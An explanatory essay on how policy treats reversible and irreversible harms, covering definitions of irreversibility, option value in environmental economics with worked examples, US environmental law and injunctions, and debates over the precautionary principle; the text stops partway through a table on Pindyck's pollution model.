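# Reversible and Irreversible Harms: When to Experiment and When to Restrict

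## What makes a harm irreversible, and why policy treats it differently

A common rule in risk policy is that people should experiment when they could undo the possible harms, correcting problems as they appear. When the harms would be irreversible, they should wait, proceed in small stages, or decide beforehand what evidence would lead to tighter restrictions.

If a shop allows exchanges, the quickest way to find out whether a pair of shoes fits is to take it home and walk around in it. It is better to wait before eating a wild mushroom that nobody has identified, because some species destroy the liver and the eater would find out too late. Most people lean towards choices they can reverse. Leiden University, describing a research project on such choices, mentions shops that exchange purchases within two weeks and employers who prefer temporary contracts. But it also reports that people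 tend to be less satisfied with an outcome they can still reverse than with a final one.

The rule seems obvious in these cases because nobody disputes which harms are reversible. Most policy disputes are harder, and the first difficulty is deciding what "irreversible" means.

### Every loss is irreversible, or none is

In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008) points out that every loss is irreversible in one sense, because time runs only one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, he can't get the afternoon back. If a government delays an Alaskan oil project by five years, nobody can ever use that oil during those years. Whether an act counts as irreversible depends largely on how one describes it. "Using this land in May for a highway" is irreversible once May is over, but "using this land for a highway" is reversible,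 since the government can tear up the road later.

Pols and Romijn (2017), in *Evaluating irreversible social harms*, note that in another sense no change is irreversible, because with enough time, energy and money someone could in principle undo its effects. But if every change is irreversible, or none is, the term can't distinguish between changes. They therefore treat reversibility as relational: how reversible a change is depends on the capacities, values and resources of the people it affects. For villagers whose soil has washed away, for example, the loss is effectively irreversible, even though soil forms again on a geological timescale.

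That suggests a working definition in which a harm is reversible if someone can restore the earlier state with an amount of effort, money and time that those affected could accept. It is irreversible if nobody can restore that state, or if doing so would take so much that there would be no point. Reversibility is therefore a matter of degree, and few harms are at either extreme.

Scientists are often less explicit. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025) screened the full text of 996 articles and found 91 that used the two concepts substantively. Of those 91, 74.7 percent gave no definition, although 27.5 percent warned of an outcome or signalled urgency. Some authors used "irreversible" for changes that can never be undone, such as extinction, while others used it for changes that can't be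 undone on a timescale that matters to people. The review left out research centred on human well-being, so its figures describe how natural scientists use the terms.

Even careful definitions of irreversibility differ. Buhr and colleagues record that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate science, changed its definition between its fifth and sixth reports. The earlier definition compares the time a system needs to recover with the time it took to reach the damaged state. The later one compares recovery time with whatever "time scale of interest" the analyst has chosen. Suppose a lake turns foul in five years and needs sixty to clear. The change is irreversible under the earlier definition. Under the later one, it is irreversible for a planner who thinks in decades but reversible for one who thinks in centuries. Both definitions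 count only recovery through natural processes, so neither would classify the lake differently if the town could dredge it clean in two years, which is a serious omission for policy.

### Lost flexibility and lost uniqueness

Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm have one of two concerns. The first is the loss of flexibility, an idea from environmental economics. While important facts are missing, a step that closes off other choices does harm beyond its direct damage, so it is worth giving something up to keep those choices open. Economists call the benefit of keeping them open option value. For example, Sunstein says that couples have reason to do far more to keep their options open before marrying if divorce is difficult than if it is easy.

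The second conception comes from environmental ethics and concerns things that nothing can replace. If a species of tiger dies out, people lose something they never valued on the same scale as money. If engineers replace a wild river with an artificial channel, the water may flow as before, but the river's origins and history are gone. Philosophers call such goods incommensurable, which does not mean they are infinitely valuable. People will pay only a certain amount to protect an endangered species, just as they take some precautions for their children and skip others.

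If irreversibility means lost flexibility, regulators should pay a premium to avoid the irreversible option, with the size of the premium depending on the details. Sunstein concedes that no particular course follows if it means the loss of something unique, only that decision-makers should think about the loss as more than a cost. He considers the first conception the better fit for climate change and the second for extinction. His later *Irreversibility* (2010) applies both to public health questions such as the overuse of antibiotics.

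The two overlap, because destroying something unique also removes an option. The present generation is badly placed to judge what that option is worth, since, as the political philosopher Kai Spiekermann observes in *Irreversible Losses* (2019), nobody knows which conceptions of the good distant generations will choose to live by. In a later chapter, *Irreversible loss* (2022), Spiekermann gives three reasons for avoiding some irreversible losses: prudence under uncertainty, people's wish that certain goods should outlast them, and possible duties to future generations. The third is the hardest to spell out. In *Assessing risk management interventions from the perspective of intergenerational justice*, Doorn (2025) proposes that the living owe future generations resources that preserve their room for choice, which makes the duty another form of preserving flexibility.

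### The action, the harm and the policy

People who argue about reversibility are often asking different questions, such as whether an action can be reversed, whether the harm it causes can be, or whether the policy that allowed it can be.

A firm's power to recall a product is good evidence that it can stop supplying the product, but not that anyone can repair the harm already done. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a recall in its *Investigations Operations Manual* (2022) as a firm's removal or correction of a marketed product that breaks the law. Class I recalls cover products with a reasonable probability of causing serious adverse health consequences or death. Class II covers products that may cause "temporary or medically reversible" harm, or whose chance of causing serious harm is remote. A firm can take its product back in either class, but withdrawing a drug that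 has killed people only prevents further deaths.

Bergen (2017), in *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies*, makes the same distinction for whole technologies. Some hazards come to light only after a technology is in use, so Bergen treats its introduction as an experiment that society might one day want to end. A technology is reversible only if people can both stop its further development and deployment and undo its undesirable outcomes. A country that closes its last reactor meets the first condition but still has the waste, which poses problems for between 5,000 and 200,000 years, depending on the fuel cycle. Burying that waste deep underground is not reversible either, according to *Reversible experiments putting geological disposal to the test*, in part because stopping the further development of such a repository would be difficult.

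Repealing a policy does not necessarily undo its effects. *Reversibility and Democracy* (MacKenzie, Setälä and Kyllönen, 2025) describes elections as animated by the possibility of reversing the course of laws and policies. A parliament that permits logging in an ancient forest can repeal the permit after the next election, but that won't restore the trees already felled. Protective policies can also have irreversible effects. Doorn discusses a proposal for two enormous dams, one between France and England and the other between Scotland and Norway, which would protect more than 25 million people from rising seas and turn the North Sea into a freshwater lake. A later parliament could repeal the act that authorised the dams without being able to undo the changes to the sea. Sometimes policymakers deliberately give up flexibility by making a policy hard to reverse, as in Sunstein's example of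 a constitution.

The choice between trying a policy and waiting should depend on whether the possible harm can be reversed. Even if a government can change the policy later, it may not be able to undo the harm.

### Irreversible does not mean severe

Principle 15 of the 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, refers to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". Taken literally, the "or" would include many trivial harms. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is irreversible but doesn't justify special precautions.

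Irreversibility and severity vary independently. Losing a wisdom tooth is irreversible but slight. Spiekermann compares the loss of the Great Barrier Reef, which would be irreversible and grave, with the filling-in of a local pond, which might be just as irreversible but would trouble hardly anyone. If a bank charges a customer twice and then refunds the money, the harm is both reversible and slight.

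The pollution of the Rhine in 1986, after a fire at a chemical warehouse in Basle, is a fair candidate for a grave harm that proved largely reversible. Klinke and Renn (1999), in *Prometheus Unbound*, count it among the three major technical disasters of that year, alongside Chernobyl and the loss of the Challenger space shuttle. They report that ten years later, many technical analysts were arguing that the accident had left hardly any major long-term mark on the river's ecosystem. Their scheme for evaluating risks lists irreversibility and the amount of damage as separate criteria, along with persistency (how long the damage lasts) and delay (how long it takes to show).

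Policy mostly deals with harms whose size nobody knows yet. If such a harm is irreversible, it removes the chance to respond once the facts are in, and a larger damage figure does not capture that loss of flexibility. This is a better reason for treating irreversible harms separately than their severity. Sunstein raises the objection that irreversibility may simply be part of how bad a harm is, since two hundred deaths from air pollution are worse than two hundred illnesses largely because the dead do not recover. If so, an analyst who has already counted the full length of the damage has nothing left to add. That seems right for harms whose size everyone knows in advance.

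### Restored to what, at what cost, how soon and by whom

Since so much depends on who is asking, a claim that some harm is reversible remains incomplete until it answers four questions.

Whether a harm is reversible depends on what counts as restoring the loss. If a guest breaks the host's escargot tongs and buys new ones, Pols and Romijn observe, the host has lost nothing that matters, even though the old tongs are gone. But if a developer clears a community's sacred grove, planting another of the same size does not restore what its members lost, because they valued that grove for itself. The same doubt applies to "offsetting" schemes, which let a builder destroy one habitat in exchange for preserving or increasing biodiversity elsewhere. Sunstein's *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (2018) extends "irreparable" to losses where something can be done but "it is not enough". Money does not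 fully make up for such losses, but people will still need compensation because nobody can restore what they had. Global Tipping Points, in *Irreversibility and permanence of change* (2023), expects a growing need for institutions that finance loss and damage as parts of the climate system change permanently.

Whether a harm counts as irreversible also depends on the cost of repair. Sunstein notes that even lost forests can come back, though the cost is sometimes prohibitive. Buhr and colleagues add that calling a harm "irreversible" may reflect a decision as much as a fact, because the people in charge may find repair too expensive or the public may not support it. The label can therefore be abused. A developer who wants a permit has an incentive to call the damage repairable, as does an owner who does not want to pay for repair to call it permanent.

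The speed of recovery matters because further harm can occur before it is complete. Ice sheets can regrow over geological time, but species that die out in the meantime do not return. A long delay before damage appears makes recovery harder, since the harm may be well advanced before anyone starts to repair it.

The last question, by whom, is the easiest to overlook in a general classification. Pols and Romijn describe thresholds along the scale of reversibility. At the first, individuals can no longer undo a change and their community must step in. Further along, the community cannot undo it either and needs a national government or an international organisation. These thresholds depend on wealth. After a financial setback, a village may be unable to repair the same damage it could have repaired a year earlier. So no list of reversible harms holds for everyone, and a series of reversible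 harms can leave people facing one they cannot reverse.

### Prior probability, expected value and discounting

Comparing a trial with a delay numerically requires three concepts from decision theory and economics. Suppose a town is considering a new weedkiller. Based on similar chemicals, its officials estimate a 5 percent chance that the product will poison the groundwater. This is a prior probability, which is the probability someone assigns before seeing new evidence. Test results from the town's wells would then raise or lower it.

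The expected value of a choice is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, all added together. Suppose a harmless weedkiller would bring the town €10 million, but there is a 5% chance that it would poison the groundwater, which nobody could clean, and leave the town €100 million worse off. Using the product then has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100, or €4.5 million. If the town could filter the water and the loss were only €20 million, the expected value would be €8.5 million. Expected value therefore already includes the cost of undoing a harm. Option value accounts for the possibility of waiting for better tests, which neither figure includes.

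Discounting converts future gains and losses into present values by reducing them for each year of delay. At 3 percent a year, €100 due in fifty years is worth about €23 today, and €100 due in a century about €5. One reason to discount is that money can earn a return in the meantime. Another is that later generations will probably be richer, which is why the economist Thomas Schelling, whom Sunstein quotes, saw no sense in making present generations pay for the problems of future ones.

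The choice of discount rate greatly affects the estimated size of a permanent harm. At 3 percent, a loss of €1 million every year forever amounts to about €33 million today, and the first fifty years account for €26 million of that. At this rate, a harm that lasts fifty years weighs more than three quarters as much as one that never ends. At 1 percent, the permanent loss amounts to €100 million, and the first fifty years account for only €39 million. Two analysts who agree on every fact about an irreversible harm can therefore differ threefold over its size if one uses 3 percent and the other 1 percent.

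## The value of waiting before an irreversible choice

Standard cost-benefit analysis compares the expected value of a project with the expected value of leaving things as they are. For irreversible projects, that comparison can omit a cost. *Mining and Quasi-Option Value* (Costello and Kolstad, 2015) traces this idea partly to a proposal to dam the Snake River in Idaho. Cost-benefit analysis favoured the dam, even after allowing for uncertainty. The dam would have destroyed a wild river for centuries, but this didn't seem to affect the result.

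Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified lost option value as the cost missing from the analysis. A government that dams a river can no longer act on what it later learns about the river's worth. The economist Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

The argument applies only when one choice is harder to reverse than the other. Fisher and Krutilla (1983), in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation*, give the example of the geysers in Yellowstone National Park. A power company could generate electricity from the superheated water, but in time this would lower the underground pressure until the geysers stopped, and nobody could restart them. Congress can repeal the park's protection at any time, so preserving the geysers now leaves open the option of using them for power later.

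### The two-period model

*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) derives the result from a simple model. Planners must decide whether to develop a tract of wild land now. If they leave it wild, they can decide again next period, but development is permanent. They know the benefits of each choice for this period but not for the next. The model also assumes that benefits change in proportion to the area developed, so the best choice is always to develop all or none of the land.

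Let D be the value of developed land next period and P the value of preserved land. Both are uncertain, with expected values E[D] and E[P].

If the planners wait but learn nothing, they will choose next period with the information they have today. They will pick the use with the higher expected value, so the future value of waiting is max(E[P], E[D]).

If they find out the true values of P and D before choosing again, they can pick whichever use really is better. The future value of waiting is then E[max(P, D)], the average of the larger value. Option value is the difference between the two:

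option value = E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

This difference is never negative. Whatever the facts turn out to be, the larger of P and D is at least as big as each of them, so its average is at least as big as both E[P] and E[D]. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. Option value is zero only if nothing the planners could discover would improve on the choice they would make today.

If the planners develop the land now, they can expect E[D] next period whether or not they learn anything, because they can no longer act on what they learn. The prospect of learning therefore makes waiting more valuable but doesn't change the value of developing now. Fisher and Krutilla point out that this proof covers all-or-nothing choices, and that the result can fail when planners can develop any fraction of the land.

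### A town and its woodland

Suppose a town owns a wood whose plants might contain a valuable drug. Researchers already have samples and will know by next period whether the plants contain it, whatever the town does with the land. Developing the wood now would bring in €2 million this period, while leaving it alone would bring in nothing. Next period, developed land will be worth €10 million. Preserved land will be worth €30 million if the researchers find the drug, a 25 percent chance, and nothing if they don't. All amounts are present values.

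If development is final, developing now is worth 2 + 10 = 12. If the town waits, it has a 25 percent chance of learning that the plants are valuable and keeping the wood, and a 75 percent chance of learning that they are not and developing the land. The expected value of waiting is therefore 0.25 × 30 + 0.75 × 10 = 15, so the town should wait.

Planners who forgot about the research would undervalue waiting. Preserved land is worth 7.5 on average, which is less than 10, so they would expect the town to develop the wood eventually. They would then value waiting at only 10 and think the town was giving up this period's 2 for no benefit. The option value is the 5 they missed (15 − 10), which equals the 25 percent chance that the research will change the town's mind multiplied by the 20 the town would gain by changing it.

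*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes option value as a shadow tax on development that corrects for this mistake. If the planners subtract a tax of 5 from the 12 they expect from developing now, the remaining 7 is less than the 10 they expect from waiting, so they will wait even though they have ignored the research.

Acting now can be best even when the option value is positive. If developing the wood now brought in 6 this period instead of 2, development would be worth 16 in total, and the town should go ahead even though it could never restore the wood. Fisher and Hanemann quote Arrow and Fisher's statement that an action's irreversibility doesn't prove that people should avoid it. Irreversibility lowers the action's benefits, which planners then weigh against the costs "in the usual way". Waiting can also do irreversible damage, as when the climate warms while governments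 study it.

### Reversibility is a price

Suppose the town could restore the wood free of charge. Developing now would earn the town 2 this period and still let it choose the better use next period, a choice worth 15. The total would be 17, against 15 for waiting. By waiting, the town would lose this period's income and gain nothing, because development would no longer rule out any later use.

Restoration usually has some cost, c. If the researchers find the drug, the town can pay c to restore the wood and end up with 30 − c instead of 10, so restoration is worthwhile as long as c is below 20. Developing now is then worth 2 + 0.25 × (30 − c) + 0.75 × 10, or 17 − 0.25c. Waiting is still worth 15, so developing now is better only if restoration costs less than 8.

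| Cost of restoring the wood | Value of developing now | Value of waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17 | 15 | Develop now |
| 4 | 16 | 15 | Develop now |
| 8 | 15 | 15 | Equal |
| 12 | 14 | 15 | Wait |
| 20 or more | 12 | 15 | Wait |

The cutoff is 8 because the town is weighing a guaranteed gain of 2 against a 25 percent chance of having to pay for restoration. In general, the highest acceptable cost of undoing a choice is the gain from acting now divided by the probability of having to undo it. If the chance of finding the drug were 12.5 percent, the town could accept a restoration cost of up to 16.

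If restoration costs between 8 and 20, the town could restore the wood, and would if the researchers found the drug. The town should still wait, even though most people would call that development reversible. "We can always undo it later" is therefore not enough to justify going ahead. Anyone who makes that argument also needs to say what undoing would cost, how likely it is to be needed, and what society gains by acting now rather than later.

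Reversibility in this sense is a matter of degree, and depends on how much people must spend or go without to undo a choice. Fisher and Krutilla, following the economist Burton Weisbrod, conclude that planners should count the option value of preserving a place even when they could restore it, if restoration would be too costly or too slow. A felled old-growth forest may take centuries to grow back, and everything people go without during that time counts against the reversibility of felling it.

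Firms face the same calculation when they can resell what they buy. Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1996) found in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment* that a firm is generally more willing to invest if it can disinvest later, and less willing if it can expand later. If the town can restore the wood for 4, the value of developing now rises from 12 to 16.

### Why option value does not depend on risk aversion

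The town waits because it will be able to make a better choice next period, not because it dislikes risk. It compares only expected values, so it would be just as happy with a certain 7.5 as with a 25 percent chance of 30. Even a risk-neutral government therefore has a reason to be careful about irreversible steps.

The term "option value" causes some confusion because it has an older meaning in environmental economics. There it meant the extra amount, beyond the expected benefit, that a risk-averse person would pay to be sure of being able to visit a wilderness later. Fisher and Krutilla note that this amount can be negative, since preserving a river also brings risks, such as floods and power failures. Arrow and Fisher called their own concept "quasi-option value" to distinguish it from the older one.

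Fisher and Hanemann show that option value is what information is worth if the planners have already decided to wait. It differs from the value of information, which is the most that planners should pay to learn the facts. Without the research, the town's best choice would be to develop now, for 12, but with the research it would be to wait, for 15. The research is therefore worth 3, and a study that cost 4 would be a waste of money. The option value is 5, because it compares the 15 from waiting for the results with the 10 from waiting and learning nothing, which the town would never choose.

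The gap between option value and the value of information can be larger. If the immediate gain from development were 6, the town would develop whether or not anyone did the research, so the information would be worth nothing, but the option value would still be 5. In the model, option value is always at least as large as the value of information, so it is a poor guide to how much to spend on research.

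In the 1985 paper, Fisher and Hanemann agree with their critic, the economist Myrick Freeman, that option value is a result of a proper decision analysis, not an input to it. The 15 that the town expects from waiting already includes the benefit of learning, so if its planners added another 5 for option value, they would count that benefit twice.

### How large the option value can be

Fisher and Hanemann used a wild relative of corn to show how planners might estimate option value. In the late 1970s, a deliberate search found a perennial form of teosinte, corn's closest relative, in the Sierra de Manantlán, a remote mountain range in the Mexican state of Jalisco. Fisher and Krutilla report that the area was slated for development. Farmers have to replant ordinary corn every year, so a perennial hybrid could save them a lot of work. Fisher and Krutilla put the possible savings in the United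 States at around $4 billion a year, based on planting costs of $150 per hectare and 28 million hectares of corn, but warn that a perennial might yield less than the best hybrids.

Fisher and Hanemann assumed that a successful hybrid would make corn cheaper to supply. In the best case, the price at which farmers would begin to supply corn would fall from about $1.97 to $1.25 a bushel, a gain of $6.82 billion for producers and consumers. They assumed only a 25 percent chance that the hybrid would bring any benefit. They assumed a 90 percent chance that developing the land would bring a benefit, which could be as much as $7 billion.

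On these assumptions, the expected future benefit is $3.111 billion for development and $0.763 billion for preservation. Preservation is worth only about a quarter as much on average, but sometimes the hybrid would turn out to be worth more than the development, and the chance to find out first has an option value of $328 million. The government should therefore develop the land now only if this would bring in at least $328 million more in the current period than preserving it. Planners who ignored the prospect of learning would develop it for any gain in the current period, however small.

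The example is partly hypothetical, and the option value depends heavily on probabilities that Fisher and Hanemann chose. The benefits are also annual and undiscounted. Fisher and Hanemann already knew that the plant existed, so they suggested imagining that the calculation was made in 1976, the year before its discovery. The result is better evidence that a small chance of a valuable discovery can justify a delay than of the hillside's value.

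Empirical estimates of option value are scarce. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about improving the water in Clear Lake, Iowa, the option to wait a year and learn more was worth over 75 percent of what people would pay on average for the improvement. These two results differ too much to justify assuming a standard size for option value.

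If little is lost by waiting, even a small option value can justify it. Costello and Kolstad studied the owner of a mine whose extraction costs, including environmental damage, are expected to match those elsewhere. In the standard theory of exhaustible resources, the price of ore rises at a rate that lets this owner do equally well by mining now or later. But if the environmental damage is uncertain and the owner will learn more about it before the world's reserves run out, waiting is better, however small the uncertainty. They had in mind the Pebble Mine, a proposed gold and copper mine near an important salmon fishery in Alaska. Postponing it would leave all of the ore in the ground for later use.

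### Firms that wait to invest

Much the same reasoning appears in the theory of business investment. In *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, McDonald and Siegel (1982) begin with a government planning a canal through Everglades National Park, then turn to firms deciding when to pay for an irreversible project. They note that waiting would have no value if the firm were always certain to get its money back.

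In one model of investment, the value of a project's benefits fluctuates at random. Suppose the interest rate is 2 percent and the benefits have no expected growth but vary with a standard deviation of about 14 percent a year. A firm should then wait to invest until the benefits are worth twice the project's cost. Even if the project would only break even today, the right to invest in it is worth 25 cents for every dollar the project would cost.

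Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck brought this approach to a wide audience in their book *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994). One of their examples is a factory that costs $1,600 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 this year. From next year on it will sell for either $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10 percent, building the factory now has an expected net value of $600, so a standard analysis would approve it. But if the firm waits a year and builds only if the price has gone up, the investment is worth $773 today. Dixit and Pindyck argue that a firm that invests now should count the value of the lost option to wait as part of the investment's cost.

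The Dixit-Pindyck option value is equivalent to the environmental one only in special cases. For the factory, the Dixit-Pindyck value is $173 and the environmental value is $227. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that the two were equivalent. *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015) recounts how the economists Mensink and Requate found an error in the argument, which Fisher conceded.

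*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) explains the difference between the two values of waiting. Dixit and Pindyck compare a firm that can wait and learn with one that must invest now or never. Arrow, Fisher and Henry compare waiting and learning with waiting without learning. In the town's case, the Dixit-Pindyck value is 15 − 12 = 3, and the Arrow-Fisher-Henry value is 15 − 10 = 5.

Both values lead to the right decision if planners use them correctly. Planners who use the Dixit-Pindyck value should wait whenever it is above zero. Those who use the environmental value, which is 5 here, should compare it with the 2 the town would gain by developing now rather than next period.

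Comparing the environmental value with the whole advantage of developing now over never developing can lead to the wrong choice. Suppose the immediate gain were 3. Waiting would be worth 15 and developing now 13, so the town should wait. But developing now would also be worth 5.5 more than the 7.5 the town could expect from preserving the wood forever, and because 5.5 is more than the environmental value of 5, the comparison would favor developing. The finance paper recommends the Dixit-Pindyck value for practical work partly because the environmental value needs a correction to avoid this mistake. Traeger agrees that the Dixit-Pindyck value makes for a simpler rule, but considers the environmental value more useful for showing how much of the benefit of waiting comes from learning.

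### The assumption that waiting brings knowledge

The argument depends on planners learning as much by leaving the land alone as by developing it. Fisher and Hanemann call this "a very important assumption", and it is reasonable for wild corn. People found the plant by searching for it, and plant breeders learn its value by working with it. Clearing the hillside would have taught them nothing about that value. Fisher and Krutilla add that, if anything, this kind of research depends on preserving the habitat.

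But waiting produces knowledge only if somebody does the research and pays for it. If nobody were testing the town's plants, waiting would be worth 10 and developing now would be worth 12, so a delay would cost the town 2. If the research might not be finished in time, the town should wait only if the chance of getting an answer by next period is above 40 percent. The same test applies to any moratorium that governments justify by the need to know more. The OECD chapter concludes that delay gains nothing if nobody can resolve the uncertainty.

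Sometimes people can learn what they need to know only by going ahead with some development. Companies may have to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California, for example, to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. Fisher and Hanemann, who gave this example in 1985, accept that the need to drill strengthens the case for at least some development. But they argue that such cases are unusual in conservation disputes, where the main uncertainty is usually about environmental costs or the benefits of preservation, and scientists can study those without developing the land.

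That is an empirical claim, as they acknowledge, and it may be true of medicinal plants but false of a new technology. If a harm appears only once people use something, they learn nothing about the harm by waiting, so the option value of waiting is zero.

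## Irreversible harm in law, and the irreversible costs of precaution

The US Congress wrote irreversibility into environmental law about five years before Arrow and Fisher published their model. The idea has since spread to treaties, and courts have long had their own version. All these rules treat lasting damage as a special case, but they require very different things of officials, and most don't specify how much a government should give up to avoid it.

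### What the law asks of officials

The U.S. *National Environmental Policy Act of 1969* (NEPA), in its 2025 text, requires the responsible official to write a detailed statement before a federal agency takes a major action that would significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. Among other things, the statement must cover "any irreversible and irretrievable commitments of Federal resources" that the action would involve.

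The official doesn't have to avoid those commitments. In *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989), the Supreme Court held that NEPA forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so it allows an agency to flood a valley that the agency has properly described.

Congress added the word "Federal" to the clause in 2023. The earlier wording, preserved in notes to the U.S. Code, covered commitments of any resources. An agency approving a mine must now list the public land the mine would use up, but no longer has to list a private forest under this clause. Other clauses still require it to describe the foreseeable environmental effects.

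Two other provisions in the current text resemble the economic analysis of waiting. An agency must consider the environmental harm that could follow if it does nothing. It must also commission new research that is essential to a reasoned choice between the alternatives, unless the cost or delay would be unreasonable, which is a rough test of whether the information is worth obtaining.

More than 100,000 federal actions a year fall under the act, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Judicial Review and the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA)* (2025), though only those with significant effects need the full statement. Because the duty is procedural, enforcing it has depended heavily on opponents being able to sue. On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed a law that CBS News, in *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* (2026),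 calls the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. Joule Post's *BAAJA Permitting Reform Becomes Law and Cuts NEPA Lawsuits to 150 Days* (2026) reports that opponents now have 150 days to challenge a review, down from six years. A court that finds a flaw can no longer cancel the approval and can only send the review back for correction. A developer could therefore finish clearing a site while the agency is still correcting its review of the damage.

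Under Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, governments must not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures where damage could be serious or irreversible. They can still refuse to act because a measure costs too much or because the threat isn't serious enough. The declaration isn't legally binding, but the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, a treaty from the same year, contains a similar sentence. Its Article 3 says that governments "should" take precautionary measures and that climate policies should be cost-effective.

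Courts use a stricter test before granting a preliminary injunction, an order that stops someone from acting until a judge has decided the case. In American law, the person asking must show they are likely to suffer "irreparable harm" without the injunction, which usually means harm that money could not make good after the trial. The Supreme Court set out the full test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), in which environmental groups wanted to restrict the navy's use of sonar in training off California because it could injure whales. The Court said a possibility of irreparable harm was not enough. The groups also had to show that they were likely to win the case, that the balance of hardships favored them, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. They lost because the Court thought the navy's need for realistic training outweighed any lasting injury to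 the whales.

An injunction can itself do irreparable harm. Judge Richard Posner put this into a formula in *American Hospital Supply v. Hospital Products* (1986). Let P be the probability that the plaintiff will win at trial. The court should grant the injunction if

P × (harm to the plaintiff without it) > (1 − P) × (harm to the defendant with it)

Each side's harm includes only what the final judgment could not repair. Suppose residents have a 30 percent chance of winning a case against a logging company. Felling the trees would do them $10 million of irreparable harm, and a delay would cost the company an unrecoverable $2 million. The judge should stop the felling, because 0.3 × $10 million = $3 million is more than 0.7 × $2 million = $1.4 million. If the delay would cost the company $5 million, the second figure rises to $3.5 million and the felling should go ahead. Federal rules generally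 require the plaintiff to post security for the defendant's losses if the injunction proves mistaken, although judges often set a token amount in environmental cases.

So the injunction test counts the irreversible costs on both sides. Principle 15 says nothing about whether the precaution itself can be undone.

### Sunstein's principle and the paralysis objection

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein proposed the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle to help regulators decide how much to spend on precaution. Under this principle, if a harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how likely or how large it is, they should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. For climate change, the price of that option is the cost of cutting emissions before scientists know how bad the warming will be.

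Unlike Principle 15, this principle requires officials to estimate what they might learn, when they would learn it, and what they would then do differently. If the restriction costs more than the flexibility is worth, they should allow the project. If they expect to learn nothing, the flexibility is worth nothing, although an ordinary comparison of costs and benefits may still favor a restriction.

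Sunstein proposed his principle partly because he had rejected a more demanding one. Writers distinguish weak and strong forms of the precautionary principle. Under weak forms, such as Principle 15, uncertainty is not a good enough reason to do nothing. Sunstein does not object to these forms, since people routinely take precautions against unlikely events, such as burglary.

Strong forms of the precautionary principle require governments to act. The best-known example is the Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists drew up in Wisconsin in 1998. It calls for precautionary measures whenever an activity threatens human health or the environment, even if scientists have not fully established cause and effect. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Unlike Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, it does not require the possible damage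 to be serious or irreversible, or the measures to be cost-effective.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. The insecticide DDT harms birds and may harm people, so the principle seems to require a ban. But DDT also kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria, and a ban could lead to more deaths in some poor countries, so the principle seems to forbid the ban as well. Similarly, a new drug may have undetected side effects, but patients may die if regulators hold it back for more tests. Sunstein argues that people who find the principle helpful are usually looking at only some of the risks, such as the danger of the new drug but not the danger of the disease.

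The philosopher Daniel Steel replies in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015) that any usable version of the principle must specify how bad a harm has to be and how much evidence for it is needed. The same version must not also rule out the precaution it recommends. Suppose a regulator requires a plausible scientific mechanism and a risk of many deaths before it acts. A pesticide might meet that standard while the side effects of banning it do not, because farmers have a good substitute. The regulator can then ban the pesticide without contradiction.

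This keeps the principle from paralyzing regulators when the two risks are clearly unequal. But regulators can identify those cases only by examining the risks of the restriction as closely as those of the product, which is what Sunstein wanted them to do. When both courses could cause deaths on a similar scale, regulators still need a way to compare the two.

### Two irreversibilities that pull in opposite directions

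One can make the same objection using option value. A government that restricts a pollutant also makes an irreversible choice if it can't recover the cost of the restriction. Pindyck's *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics* (2001) examines what happens when both the policy and the damage are hard to undo.

Suppose a government makes power companies install scrubbers, which remove pollutants from chimney smoke. If the smoke later turns out to be harmless, the companies can't recover what they spent. These sunk costs are a reason to wait for better information. But pollution builds up while the government waits, and some of the damage may last for decades or forever, which is a reason to act early. A standard cost-benefit analysis leaves out both effects, so it could lead the government to act too soon or too late.

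Pindyck illustrated this with a simple model. A government can stop emissions of 300,000 tons a year by adopting a policy that costs $2 billion, none of which it can recover. Each ton of the pollutant in the environment does $20 of damage a year, and 2 percent of the pollutant breaks down every year. Ten years from now, the government will find out whether the true damage is $10 or $30 a ton, and the two are equally likely. The discount rate is 4 percent.

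Stopping the emissions today would prevent damage worth $2.5 billion, $500 million more than the policy costs. A standard analysis would therefore adopt it.

A government that waits ten years will adopt the policy only if the damage turns out to be $30 a ton. Waiting postpones the $2 billion expense, and half the time avoids it altogether, which saves $1.330 billion on average in present value. But it also allows ten more years of emissions, which do $824 million of damage. If the damage turns out to be $10 a ton, the government will let the emissions continue forever, which adds $419 million to the expected cost. The total cost of waiting is $1.243 billion, so the government should wait, but the net gain is only $87 million.

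Changing the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Assumptions | Saved by waiting | Damage from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $1.330 billion | $1.243 billion | Wait |
| Pollutant breaks down half as fast | $1.330 billion | $1.492 billion | Act now |
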